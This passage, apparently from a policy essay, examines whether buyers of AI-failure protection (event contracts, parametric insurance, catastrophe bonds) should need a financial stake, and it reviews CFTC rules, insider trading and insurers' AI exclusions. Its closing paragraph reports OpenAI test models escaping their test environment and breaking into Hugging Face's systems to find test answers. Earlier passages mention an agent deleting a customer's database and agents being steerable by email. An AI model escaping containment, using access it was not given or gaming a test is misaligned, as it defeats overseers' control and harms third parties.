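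Provisional approval is a partial answer. Posner and Weyl suggest it for cases where the agency cannot predict how people will use a product. The agency would collect data from sellers on actual use and decide later, but it would still have to know what else each buyer owns. Saule Omarova, in *From Reaction to Prevention*, proposes a similar system that would also test whether the seller can manage the risk and whether the product endangers the wider financial system. Those tests would have addressed AIG's failure more directly. Omarova admits that it may be difficult even to decide what counts as a separate product.

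Other critics expect an agency to reject too many products. A post on the blog Truth on the Market argues that officials would be blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely noticed for rejecting a useful one. The post and David Henderson's reply on Econlib also argue that speculators produce information by betting on what they expect to happen.

Posner and Weyl answer that last point well for credit default swaps, since bond prices already show how likely investors think a default is. Their answer is much weaker for AI incidents, because no bond or share price shows the chance of one particular agent deleting a customer's records. Experts also disagree widely about AI risks, so the agency would predict from its survey that people would gamble heavily on the subjects where they have most to learn from a price.

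### Protection on a named AI developer

A credit default swap on an AI developer would pay if the developer failed to meet its debts. It would protect a customer poorly, because the developer could easily survive a $1 million data deletion and might default for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Someone who wanted to insure against the deletion would need a contract that names the developer's agent and pays when the agent destroys data. That could be an event contract, which is subject to a separate American rule, or a parametric insurance policy, which pays when a measured event occurs, without proof of loss.

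The history of the Potts opinion suggests that a stake requirement for AI would have to cover all of these forms. If it applied only to insurance, sellers could avoid it by writing contracts that don't mention the buyer's loss. US states could not use their insurance laws to regulate such a contract if it counted as a swap.

A customer could also behave like an empty creditor. Suppose the agent deletes records worth $1 million, and the developer offers to recover most of them, which would save the customer $700,000. If the customer holds a contract that pays $800,000 only when the data is permanently lost, it does better by refusing help, even though it has a stake and the payout is less than its total loss. A contract that also covered the cost of recovery would remove much of this incentive, just as a swap that covers renegotiation gives a lender less reason to insist on bankruptcy.

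A developer could copy Hovnanian even more cheaply by letting its agent delete some worthless records in its own subsidiary's account, in return for money from someone who holds contracts that pay out on a deletion. ISDA's solution would work here too if the contract required real harm to an independent customer. But near misses would then no longer count, and a market that priced them could give customers an early warning.

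The European test would be harder to copy. A fund could compare the developer's share price with the price of protection, but a customer's records have no daily price from which to calculate a correlation. The customer would have to rely on an estimate of its losses, which someone would have to check.

AI incidents also leave less time for anyone to intervene. The agent that erased PocketOS's database took nine seconds. By contrast, when a lender tries to push a company into default, the protection sellers can sue, or lend the company enough to survive. Solus had months to fight Hovnanian's plan.

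## Contracts on events and whether AI failures may be traded

In the United States, an event contract that paid when an AI agent deleted a customer's records would probably count as a swap, because the legal definition covers any agreement that pays depending on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal published in June, explains that anyone who offers such contracts to the public must run an exchange registered with the agency. Trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

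American law does not require a buyer on these exchanges to have a stake. Several of its rules depend on whether someone can control the event.

### What an exchange may list

Under federal law, an "excluded commodity" includes an event that has economic consequences and is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. This control test suits a private deal between two companies that know each other, but an exchange does not know who the parties will be when it lists a contract. A contract on a deletion might meet the definition when it is listed but stop meeting it once one of the developer's engineers buys one.

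The CFTC can bar event contracts as contrary to the public interest only if they involve excluded commodities. Read literally, this limit could have the odd result that the engineer's purchase takes the contract outside that power, because it fails the condition about control. The contract would still be a swap, since the definition of a swap has no such condition.

A separate rule covers the engineer better. Exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and they must monitor trading for manipulation. But each exchange certifies to the CFTC that its own new contracts comply with the law, and it can open trading on the next business day. If the agency's staff disagree, the CFTC can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks a change in the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement action.

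The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC the power to bar contracts on public-interest grounds, under what lawyers call the Special Rule. The rule applies to contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. AI failures are not on this list, and the CFTC can add similar activities only by making a new regulation.

### The lost economic purpose test

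American derivatives law once came closer to requiring a stake. According to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, from 1974 to 2000 exchanges needed the CFTC's approval before listing a futures contract. They had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest, which Congress understood to include an economic purpose. A 1975 guideline required exchanges to show that businesses could be expected to use the contract more than occasionally, to hedge or to learn the going price.

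The test applied to the product, not to each buyer. Once an exchange had shown that farmers and millers needed wheat futures, people with no stake in wheat could buy them too.

A committee advising the CFTC objected to the test in 1976, arguing that almost any contract people traded would bring economic benefits and that a useless one would attract no trade. The CFTC now calls the test controversial and difficult to apply, and points out that nobody ever used it to prohibit a contract. The test may still have deterred some contracts, because exchanges knew about it when they decided what to submit. But it left room for contracts on new kinds of risk. The CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992 and on temperatures in Atlanta in 1999. A contract on failures of a widely used AI system could probably have passed the test, since many businesses would lose money from such a failure.

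When Congress added the Special Rule, ten years after repealing the economic purpose test, two senators discussed its purpose on the Senate floor. Dianne Feinstein wanted the CFTC to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it should prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". In its June proposal, the CFTC concludes that this conversation did not bring back the test, and that remarks by individual legislators are poor evidence of what Congress meant. The law's text supports that reading. Congress listed activities such as terrorism and war, so a disaster that an AI system causes by accident falls outside the list, however devastating.

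In 2011 the CFTC turned the power into a flat ban. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* describes the regulation as covering contracts that involve, relate to or refer to any of the five activities. According to the law firm Cahill, the regulation neither defined the activities nor specifically required the agency to consider the public interest, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. The CFTC used the Special Rule only twice, against political contracts proposed by the exchange Nadex in 2012 and by Kalshi in 2023, and Kalshi sued and won.

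In 2024 the CFTC proposed to declare every contract involving one of the five activities contrary to the public interest. Under a new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that plan in February 2026 and published a different one in June (CFTC, 2026).

### The rule of 4 December 2026

The CFTC approved the final version on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It makes two main changes. The first narrows what it means for a contract to "involve" a listed activity. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), a contract now involves an activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity, so a contract that merely touches on war or crime is no longer covered.

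The other change is that the CFTC must find a particular contract contrary to the public interest before blocking it. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the timetable. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and then runs as follows.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 15 | The exchange receives the CFTC's written concerns |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
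| Day 60 | The Director of Market Oversight may send a recommendation to the commissioners, if the General Counsel agrees |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| Day 90 | The commissioners may issue a final order |

The review can run longer only if the exchange asks for or agrees to more time. If the commissioners issue no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the exchange. A contract on whether a chatbot will be offline next Tuesday could open, trade and pay out before a review had to start.

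In the overwhelming majority of cases, the CFTC expects to find against contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. For the rest, it will weigh several factors, including the risk of manipulation, the reliability of settlement and the possible misuse of confidential information. The June proposal gave limited weight to whether people would use a contract directly as a hedge. EconoTimes lists hedging value and the value of the price as information among the factors in the final rule, but reports no fixed weight for either. An exchange could therefore argue that customers need a contract to protect themselves, but it would not know how much weight the CFTC would give that argument.

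The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than February 2027.

### Four contracts on AI failures

The table applies the rule to four possible contracts. The second column gives the likely answer under the new definition of "involve".

| Contract pays if | Does settlement depend on a listed activity? | Who could change the result | Value as a hedge |
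|---|---|---|---|
| A named chatbot is offline on a given day | No | The developer's staff, or attackers who overload the service | Good for businesses that rely on the chatbot |
| A named laboratory reports a serious incident | No | The laboratory | Poor, since the report may come long after the loss, or never |
| An AI-enabled attack hits a power grid | Yes, a crime and perhaps terrorism or war | Attackers, and officials who decide what caused the damage | Good for businesses that lose power, if someone can prove the cause |
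| A public database records more than a set number of AI incidents in a year | Usually no | People who submit reports, and the database's editors | Poor for one business, better for an insurer with many AI customers |

The contract would pay if the chatbot went offline, whether the cause was a criminal attack or a broken cable. Because settlement does not depend on a crime, the Special Rule does not apply, and the CFTC would never begin its public-interest review, which covers manipulation and confidential information. The exchange would be bound only by the general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, and it would be the first to decide whether it had met that duty.

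The laboratory's report is even easier to control. A safety manager could decide the contract's outcome without causing any harm, by publishing on 2 January instead of 30 December or by describing an incident as "moderate". The exchange could make the contract harder to manipulate by paying on the incident itself, whether or not the laboratory reported it, but it would then need another way to learn what had happened.

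The attack on the grid is the only one of the four that clearly falls under the Special Rule. If the contract required an attack by terrorists or a foreign state, the CFTC would almost certainly block it. If it covered any criminal attack, the agency would have to weigh the factors, and a factory that could not otherwise insure against a blackout would have a good argument that it needed the contract as a hedge. But the exchange could avoid the review by rewording the contract to pay whenever the grid failed for six hours, whatever the cause, so that it would not depend on a crime. Someone planning an attack could profit just as much from the reworded contract, and the payout would no longer depend on officials identifying the cause.

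The database contract looks the safest, but it is vulnerable to manipulation when the count nears the threshold, because a single incident can then decide the payout. Suppose the contract pays $1 if the database records more than 400 incidents, and it has recorded exactly 400 by late December. A trader with 100,000 contracts could collect $100,000 by getting one doubtful report accepted. The exchange could largely prevent this by removing the threshold and having each contract pay a tenth of a cent for every recorded incident. The same report would then earn the trader $100.

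That change would make the contract harder to corrupt but no better as a hedge. A customer that loses $1 million of data adds one entry to a database that may contain hundreds. To cover that loss, the contract would have to base its payout on the customer's own records, and the people closest to those records could then decide the result.

Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) lists economic and financial indicators, exchange rates, elections and awards as categories that the CFTC expressly placed outside the Special Rule in June. These exclusions do not settle whether contracts on AI failures may be traded. Kalshi and Polymarket have listed contracts on which company's AI model will lead a public ranking on a given date, but these resemble an awards contest more than an incident, and they do not help a business estimate the chance that its agent will delete its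 data. Sport reportedly accounts for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

### Insurable interest as the model, control as the rule

The law professors Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to decide, before trading starts, whether market participants could influence the event. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if one or more participants can materially influence the event, through their own conduct or through people they have influence over. They would keep such contracts off exchanges, especially those on small, specific outcomes. Their examples include website outages, so the chatbot contract would probably be excluded. They would also exclude contracts that would create a severe incentive to do harm or reveal secrets.

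They mainly borrow the timing of the insurable interest doctrine, under which the law refuses to recognise a wager on a stranger's life at the outset instead of waiting to prosecute a murderer. But they judge a contract by who can influence the event rather than who would lose from it.

A stake requirement and the control test can give opposite results for the same person. A customer that would lose $1 million if an agent deleted its records has an obvious stake, so a stake requirement would let it buy a contract on those records. But the customer also decides what the agent can reach, which would make the contract corruption-prone, so the control test would reject it for everyone. A retired teacher who thinks AI incidents will become more common has no special stake in the database's yearly count and no power over it. The stake requirement would turn the teacher away, while the control test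 would let the teacher trade on the count.

Macey and Enriques single out manipulation that changes the event itself because they think markets and existing laws deal better with other kinds. A trader can try to push up a price by buying heavily, but this usually loses the trader money. If a contract is worth 5 cents and the trader bids it up to 20, other people will sell at four times its value. A trader can also spread lies about the event, which is ordinary fraud. But when a trader changes the event, the contract pays the trader for doing so, and the harm may reach people who have never traded.

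The main difficulty is deciding how much influence is too much, since anyone who can email an agent may be able to influence it. If an exchange decides that all of these people have too much influence, it cannot list a contract on any named agent that reads messages from strangers. But it will miss some of the most likely saboteurs if it counts only people with official access.

Keeping these contracts off exchanges also removes the closest hedges. Macey and Enriques think little would be lost, because trading in prediction markets has so far been too thin for serious hedging, and businesses use ordinary options and futures instead. That argument is convincing for interest rates but less so for AI failures, because there are no ordinary futures on them and some insurers are withdrawing cover. The Spanish club Osasuna's insurance against relegation, which ended up on Kalshi, suggests that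 insurers will use these markets when they have few alternatives.

### Trading on what other people do not know

Macey and Enriques are much more tolerant of traders who know more than others. They argue that a stock market directs savings to companies, whereas a prediction market mainly produces a price, which estimates how likely an event is. Better-informed traders make that estimate more accurate. Macey and Enriques would therefore let people who obtained their information lawfully trade, and rely on existing law to punish those who use information in breach of a duty of confidentiality.

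In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York filed the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. According to Macey and Enriques, they alleged that an Army master sergeant had used classified information about a covert operation to buy event contracts. A month later, the same office and the CFTC filed cases against a Google engineer accused of making about $1.2 million from contracts on the company's unreleased "Year in Search" rankings. OpenAI had dismissed an employee in February for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

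Nobody was hurt by early knowledge of what people had searched for on Google, but an agent that can delete customers' records could do harm, and an engineer who knows about the flaw can often fix it. If the engineer holds contracts that pay out on a deletion, each day the fix is delayed gives those contracts another chance to pay. Macey and Enriques treat knowledge and control as separate problems, but in an AI company the person who knows about a danger is often the person responsible for removing it. A duty of confidence would probably stop the engineer from trading, but it would not stop an outside researcher who found the same flaw without breaking any agreement. That researcher would also be more likely to profit if the developer learned of the flaw late.

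Informed traders impose another cost, on customers who want protection. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent will delete a certain kind of data this year. Customers buy 1,000 contracts that pay $1 each, whatever happens. Insiders buy another 500, but only when they know a deletion is coming. Sellers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they must charge everyone the same price, p. On average they sell 1,000 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,025 contracts and pay out 0.05 × 1,500 = $75. To break even, they need:

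1,025p = 75, so p is about 7.3 cents

Without the insiders, the price would be 5 cents. Customers pay 46% more because some of the other buyers know the outcome. If the extra cost drives some customers away, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining buyers and the price has to rise again. The price may well be a better forecast on the day the insiders trade, but customers who bought earlier in the year paid for that accuracy through higher prices.

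Outsiders can measure only indirectly how common such trading is. The law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir have searched Polymarket's trading records for bets that were unusually large, well timed and profitable. The records are public but accounts can be anonymous, so it is easier to find suspicious patterns this way than to explain them. Selecting trades partly for their profits will also catch some people who were merely lucky. Macey and Enriques object that even good evidence of an information advantage cannot show whether the trader broke a duty in obtaining or using it. They are right about what prosecutors must prove, but the sellers in the example lose the same amount whether the buyer stole the information or worked it out.

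### The Pentagon's market of 2003

The argument about betting on disasters predates Kalshi. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, an online exchange for forecasts about political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. Its website included sample contracts on the assassination of Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and on a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before anyone had traded.

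Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has defended it ever since. He argues that the project was meant to forecast broad trends such as political stability, and that the examples that caused the scandal were a minor part of it. He also says that bets would have been too small to pay for an attack, and that terrorists who wanted to profit from one could already have bet against shares in much larger markets. If a terrorist did trade, he argues, the price would move and give the authorities a warning.

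The argument about small bets works when causing the event is expensive, as damaging a power grid would be for most people. It is much weaker when the event is a failure by an AI agent that anyone can email, because an email may be enough to cause the failure.

The argument about warnings has some merit. A saboteur's own purchases push up the price, which is a sign that something may be wrong and makes later purchases less profitable. In a thinly traded market, the trader who wanted a million contracts at 5 cents might find only a few thousand at that price. If a contract on a particular agent jumped from 2 cents to 15 overnight, the agent's developer would have good reason to check its permissions. But somebody has to be watching the price, and a jump may also come from one wealthy trader reacting to an alarming article.

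Senators objected to the Policy Analysis Market chiefly because they found profiting from deaths repugnant, and in 2010 Lincoln expressed much the same view with her phrase about devastating events. Evidence that such markets forecast accurately does not answer that objection, but a stake requirement could, at least in part, because a buyer who loses as much from a disaster as the contract pays does not profit from it.

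### What a stake requirement would do to the price

Prices on prediction markets are useful but imperfect forecasts. Macey and Enriques cite research by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, which found that prices were informative and became more accurate as the outcome approached. It also found that cheap contracts paid out much less often than their prices implied. Gamblers on horse races similarly bet too much on outsiders.

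This matters for AI because most contracts on serious failures would trade at low prices. If contracts priced at 5 cents paid out $1 only 3% of the time, customers would pay $50,000 for $1 million of protection worth $30,000 on average, and a newspaper that reported "a 5% chance" of disaster would overstate the risk. The overpricing would attract sellers but make the contracts a poor bargain for anyone who needs the protection.

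A stake requirement that binds only buyers would tend to push a contract's price below the true risk. Suppose a contract costs 4 cents and pays $1 if an agent deletes a customer's data this year. An outside researcher who puts the chance at 10% could not buy it, because they have no stake. Another outsider who puts the chance at 1% could still sell it. The price would leave out the views of outsiders who think the risk is higher, so it would be least reliable when they had noticed a danger that customers had missed.

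On the other hand, the rule would exclude some buyers who overpay for long shots, which could bring the price closer to the event's true probability. No prediction market seems to have tried the rule, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. The answer probably depends on whether the people who worry about a particular AI system are mostly well informed or mostly alarmed.

The rule would also make protection harder to sell, even though it placed no condition on sellers. A fund that has sold protection can get out of its position by buying the same contract. The rule could allow that, since a fund that has promised to pay $1 million after a deletion has a $1 million stake in preventing one. The rule would be harder for dealers. If a customer stops using the agent in June and sells its contracts to a dealer, the dealer holds protection without any stake until it finds another customer.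 Europe's ban on naked credit default swaps exempted such dealers, and trading still seemed to dwindle. A market in one agent's failures would start with far fewer traders than the market in Italian debt.

The sellers whom customers need are mostly speculators, who prefer to trade where they can find buyers quickly. If only customers with proven losses could buy, sellers could charge less because they would face fewer insiders. They would also have fewer buyers, and each buyer would know more than the seller about how the agent was set up. Macey and Enriques' rule would leave more buyers in the markets it allowed, but it would prohibit any market in the risk that a particular customer most wants to cover.

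### Bans on traders and the new identity rules

An exchange can also list the contract and exclude the people who control the event. Kalshi already does this, and its rule is broad enough to have covered George Santos when he traded on whether he would attend a speech. For a contract on an AI agent's failure, the exchange would have to bar staff at the agent's developer, the company that made the underlying model, the cloud provider and the customer. The ban would work only if the exchange could identify these people.

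The CFTC made that easier in November 2026, when it announced a new reporting system for contracts on which traders put up their maximum loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and that the new reporting arrangements begin on 29 January 2027. An exchange that knows who its customers are can compare them with a developer's list of employees. It can also add up the positions one person holds across several accounts, which is necessary for a position limit to be effective.

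The data will also help investigators. If an agent deletes a customer's records, they can ask the exchange who bought contracts the day before. This will be harder if an engineer tipped off a cousin, or if the trade was on a foreign platform outside the CFTC's rules. The anonymous Polymarket account in the Paris weather case shows that investigators learn little from a trading record when nobody has verified who owns the account.

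Another CFTC proposal, published on 3 December, addresses gambling, which worried Parliament more than sabotage in 1774. Gayed reports that it would restrict advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds displays, and funding accounts by credit card. These measures would limit how exchanges recruit and encourage gamblers, but people with no stake in the event could still trade.

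None of these rules would give an exchange enough information to test whether a buyer has a stake. A name and address can show that a buyer works for the developer. To find out what the buyer would lose if the agent failed, the exchange would have to ask about contracts, backups, expected sales and other investments, and then check the answers. Insurers ask many of those questions before they sell a policy. An exchange that did the same for a $50 trade would spend more on asking and checking than it earned from the fee.

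## Insurance and catastrophe bonds for AI losses

An insurer already applies a stake requirement when it asks what a customer would lose before selling a policy, so a new rule would change little in ordinary insurance. But many insurers are trying to stop covering AI losses. The alternatives include policies that pay out based on a measurement and bonds that pay out after a disaster, and these fit the rule less easily.

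### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Most business policies have covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. They are now excluding AI losses and selling separate AI policies, and they are moving faster than they did with cyber.

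In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. Form CG 40 47 removes liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to harm from a company's products or finished work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reprints the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can "create content or responses", including code.

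The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke this exclusion even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved.

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to CSIS. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. In Britain, some insurers are instead changing their policies to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

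The three ISO forms would matter little to a customer whose agent deletes its records, because insurers had largely stopped covering electronic data under general liability policies by the end of the 2010s. The customer would have to rely on its cyber policy. CSIS warns that the policy may not cover what an agent does on its own if it defines a "user" as an employee or contractor. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

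A small specialist market is developing alongside the exclusions. CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe most of the products, and Parametrix's *Critical Systems Outage Insurance* gives that company's terms.

| Cover | What it pays for | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Poor performance, false statements and regulatory violations by AI | $25 million |
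| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| Parametrix | Outages of critical computer systems | $150 million |
| OpenAI's own insurance, arranged by the broker Aon | Emerging AI risks | $300 million |

Even the largest of these is far smaller than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Some products also exclude the businesses that need them most. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use someone else's service.

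Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they claimed to offer cover in 52.7% of cases. That figure relies partly on marketing material, so the share of claims insurers would pay could be much lower. None of the products covered the accumulated losses insurers would face if one widely used model failed for thousands of their customers at once.

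### Why ordinary policies already pass

American law indirectly requires insurance holders to have a stake. Because the legal definition of a swap is broad, federal regulators adopted a safe harbour that exempts traditional insurance from swap regulation. Under *17 CFR § 240.3a69–2* (2013), the holder must have an insurable interest and carry the risk of loss throughout the contract. The holder must also prove that the loss occurred, and the payout cannot exceed the value of the interest. The contract cannot trade separately from the insured interest.

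This requirement is stricter than the British rule for ships, which requires an interest only at the time of the loss. A customer with $1 million of cover for its data would easily satisfy it. So would a developer with liability insurance, since the insurer pays only what the developer owes.

Munich Re's aiSure is an example of insurance that pays out based on a measurement but still covers a party with a genuine stake. A developer guarantees its customers that a model will reach a certain accuracy. If the model falls short, the developer owes them money, and Munich Re covers that debt. The developer has a real loss even if a particular customer was barely affected. A stake requirement would need to apply to the guarantee too, because a developer could otherwise sell one to someone who doesn't use the model.

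### Paying on a measurement

In August 2026, AIG worked with Parametrix to launch a parametric policy for cloud outages (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). Because a parametric policy pays when a measured event occurs, the insurer can pay within days, and the customer avoids a long argument about what the outage cost.

Insurance that pays out based on an index can pay someone who has lost nothing. *Insurance–but Not as We Know It* (Leonard, 2022) describes "tonner" policies, which paid if the total tonnage of ships lost worldwide in a year passed a threshold. Buyers did not need to have insured any ships. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, banned these policies because they did not require an insurable interest. A contract on the number of AI incidents in a public database would work in much the same way.

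In the United States, a parametric contract is likely to count as a derivative if the holder can collect without showing an insurable risk or proving a loss, according to the National Law Review's *Weather & Climate Risk Management Part III*. This is not certain, because a contract can fall outside the insurance safe harbour and still be insurance. Clark Hill's *New York Enacts Parametric Insurance Law* (2025) explains that New York now recognises parametric insurance by statute, without requiring proof of loss. But Kramer Levin's *Parametric Insurance Allowed in New York* quotes a definition limited to weather-related events (it includes earthquakes) that a government agency measures and reports, so a chatbot outage would not qualify.

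English law is more flexible. According to Clyde & Co's *Parametric Insurance Paper*, an insurance contract pays if a specified event against the insured's interests occurs, and a measurement can define that event. The English and Scottish Law Commissions still asked insurers to confirm that buyers of parametric policies always have an insurable interest, both when they buy the policy and when the loss occurs.

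Insurers can keep the payout close to the loss in several ways. They can estimate the loss in advance and cap the policy at that amount, increase the payout with the severity of the event, or pay nothing for the first few hours. They can also ask for proof of loss afterwards, which Leonard says is part of most parametric contracts.

Suppose a retailer loses $20,000 for every hour its AI sales assistant is offline. It buys a policy that pays $20,000 for each hour of an outage after the first two. A 12-hour outage would cost it $240,000, and the policy would pay $200,000. But if the retailer can switch to a backup, it loses only $50,000.

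| | Retailer's result without the backup | Result with the backup | Benefit of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payout | −$40,000 | +$150,000 | $190,000 |
| Payout capped at the proven loss | −$40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The cap stops the retailer from profiting, but it also removes most of the reward for reducing the damage. If bringing the backup into service cost $60,000, only the retailer with the fixed payout would have a financial reason to do it. Since the retailer cannot cause an outage at its supplier, letting it profit does little harm here. The cap matters much more if the policy pays when an agent deletes data, because the customer controls what the agent can access.

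Clyde & Co reports that in South Africa the policyholder must prove an insurable interest and some loss, but not how much it lost. This is a useful compromise because it excludes parties with no stake and lets the retailer keep the benefit of its backup. It does not stop someone with a small loss from collecting a large sum, so it would suit events that the policyholder cannot influence.

Leonard says that sophisticated buyers and sellers often decide late in their negotiations whether a contract will be insurance or a derivative. If proving a stake for insurance became burdensome, they could choose a derivative instead.

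### Why insurers hesitate to use prediction markets

Insurance Journal's *Predicting the Insurability of Prediction Markets* (2026) reports industry views on whether event contracts could protect insurers against disasters. Exchanges already offer contracts on hurricanes, which Cole Mayer of the broker Aon thinks can be essentially the same as parametric reinsurance. Sridhar Manyem of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, also thinks such a market is possible but says it is at an early stage.

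The main obstacle to insurers using event contracts to cover AI risk is capital requirements. Regulators make insurers hold capital against the policies they have sold, but let them hold less if an approved reinsurer takes on part of the risk. Mayer thinks regulators are unlikely, for now, to allow the same reduction for event contracts. Without that reduction, an insurer could still collect on its contracts after an AI disaster, but buying them would not free up capital to insure more AI customers beforehand.

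Default is a smaller concern. Regulated exchanges such as Kalshi hold the full payout in advance, so winners do not depend on the losers' ability to pay. This arrangement is expensive because someone has to lock up $1 million for every $1 million of protection, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks.

Robert Hartwig, an economist, objects that event contracts are too inflexible. They pay a fixed sum, whereas an insurer usually negotiates how much of a loss it will bear and how much the reinsurer will pay above that. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, prefers insurers' detailed disaster models to prices set by traders. His argument is good for hurricanes but weaker for AI, where insurers have little loss history to model.

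### The AI catastrophe bond, step by step

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that AI developers should buy protection from investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil is a law professor. Their bond would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond and hold the money.
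2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. Each year, the developer pays investors a coupon, which acts as its insurance premium.
4. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and investors lose that amount.
5. If no such disaster occurs before the bond ends, investors get their money back.

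Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. That could mean a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing everything. They add a reward for taking the risk, which they calculate by multiplying the expected loss by a "risk multiple". Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5, and Reti and Weil use 4 to 6 because AI disasters are so hard to predict:

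- Lower payment: 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- Higher payment: 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

The developer would therefore pay five to seven times the expected loss. Reti and Weil think a leading developer might spend about $10 million a year on this, so five developers would pay $50 million. If the annual payment is 14% of the collateral, that supports about $357 million of collateral. At 10%, it supports $500 million. Reti and Weil round this to $350 million to $500 million, and suggest that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

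If each developer issued its own bond, $10 million a year would buy between $71 million and $100 million of protection, well below the $300 million that OpenAI has reportedly obtained from insurers. The amount of protection also depends on the assumed risk. If investors expected to lose 4% a year, the same $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million in total.

A floating surcharge would rise or fall with an independent rating of each developer's safety. Reti and Weil call this rating a Catastrophic Risk Index. If it were accurate, developers would save money by becoming safer.

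They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators assume, but investors might simply dislike the product. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their other investments fell. Cyberattacks are a more familiar risk, yet Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that there had been no new catastrophe bonds for them that year in the main market for large institutions. He attributes this to wider conditions in the insurance market.

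A stake requirement for protection buyers would not prevent these bonds, because the buyer would be the developer, which has a stake in its own liability. The rule could still help by limiting the payout. If the bond paid $500 million after a measured event for which the developer owed only $100 million, the developer would gain $400 million unless the excess went to the victims.

### Who could influence the trigger

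Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger: a court award, a measured event, and total AI losses across the industry. They mainly compare the triggers' speed and accuracy, but the triggers also differ in how easily someone could manipulate them.

| Trigger | Who could influence it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | The developer and the people suing it | Hard to force a payout, easier to delay or avoid one |
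| Measured event | The developer's staff, or an outside attacker | Easy if the developer controls the system or the measurement |
| Industry losses | Companies and insurers that report losses, and whoever attributes them to AI | Hard for one company, unless the total is near the threshold |

A court award is the hardest trigger for a catastrophe bond to fake, because the victims have to prove their case. But the developer can settle before a judgment, and a bond that counted only judgments would then pay nothing. If the bond also counted settlements, the developer could agree to larger ones because the investors would cover them.

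Reti and Weil's example of a measured event is an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards switched off escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test's answers. CSIS reports that the models did not touch any customer data. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have caused a payout, even though the developer had chosen the test conditions and the harm was small.

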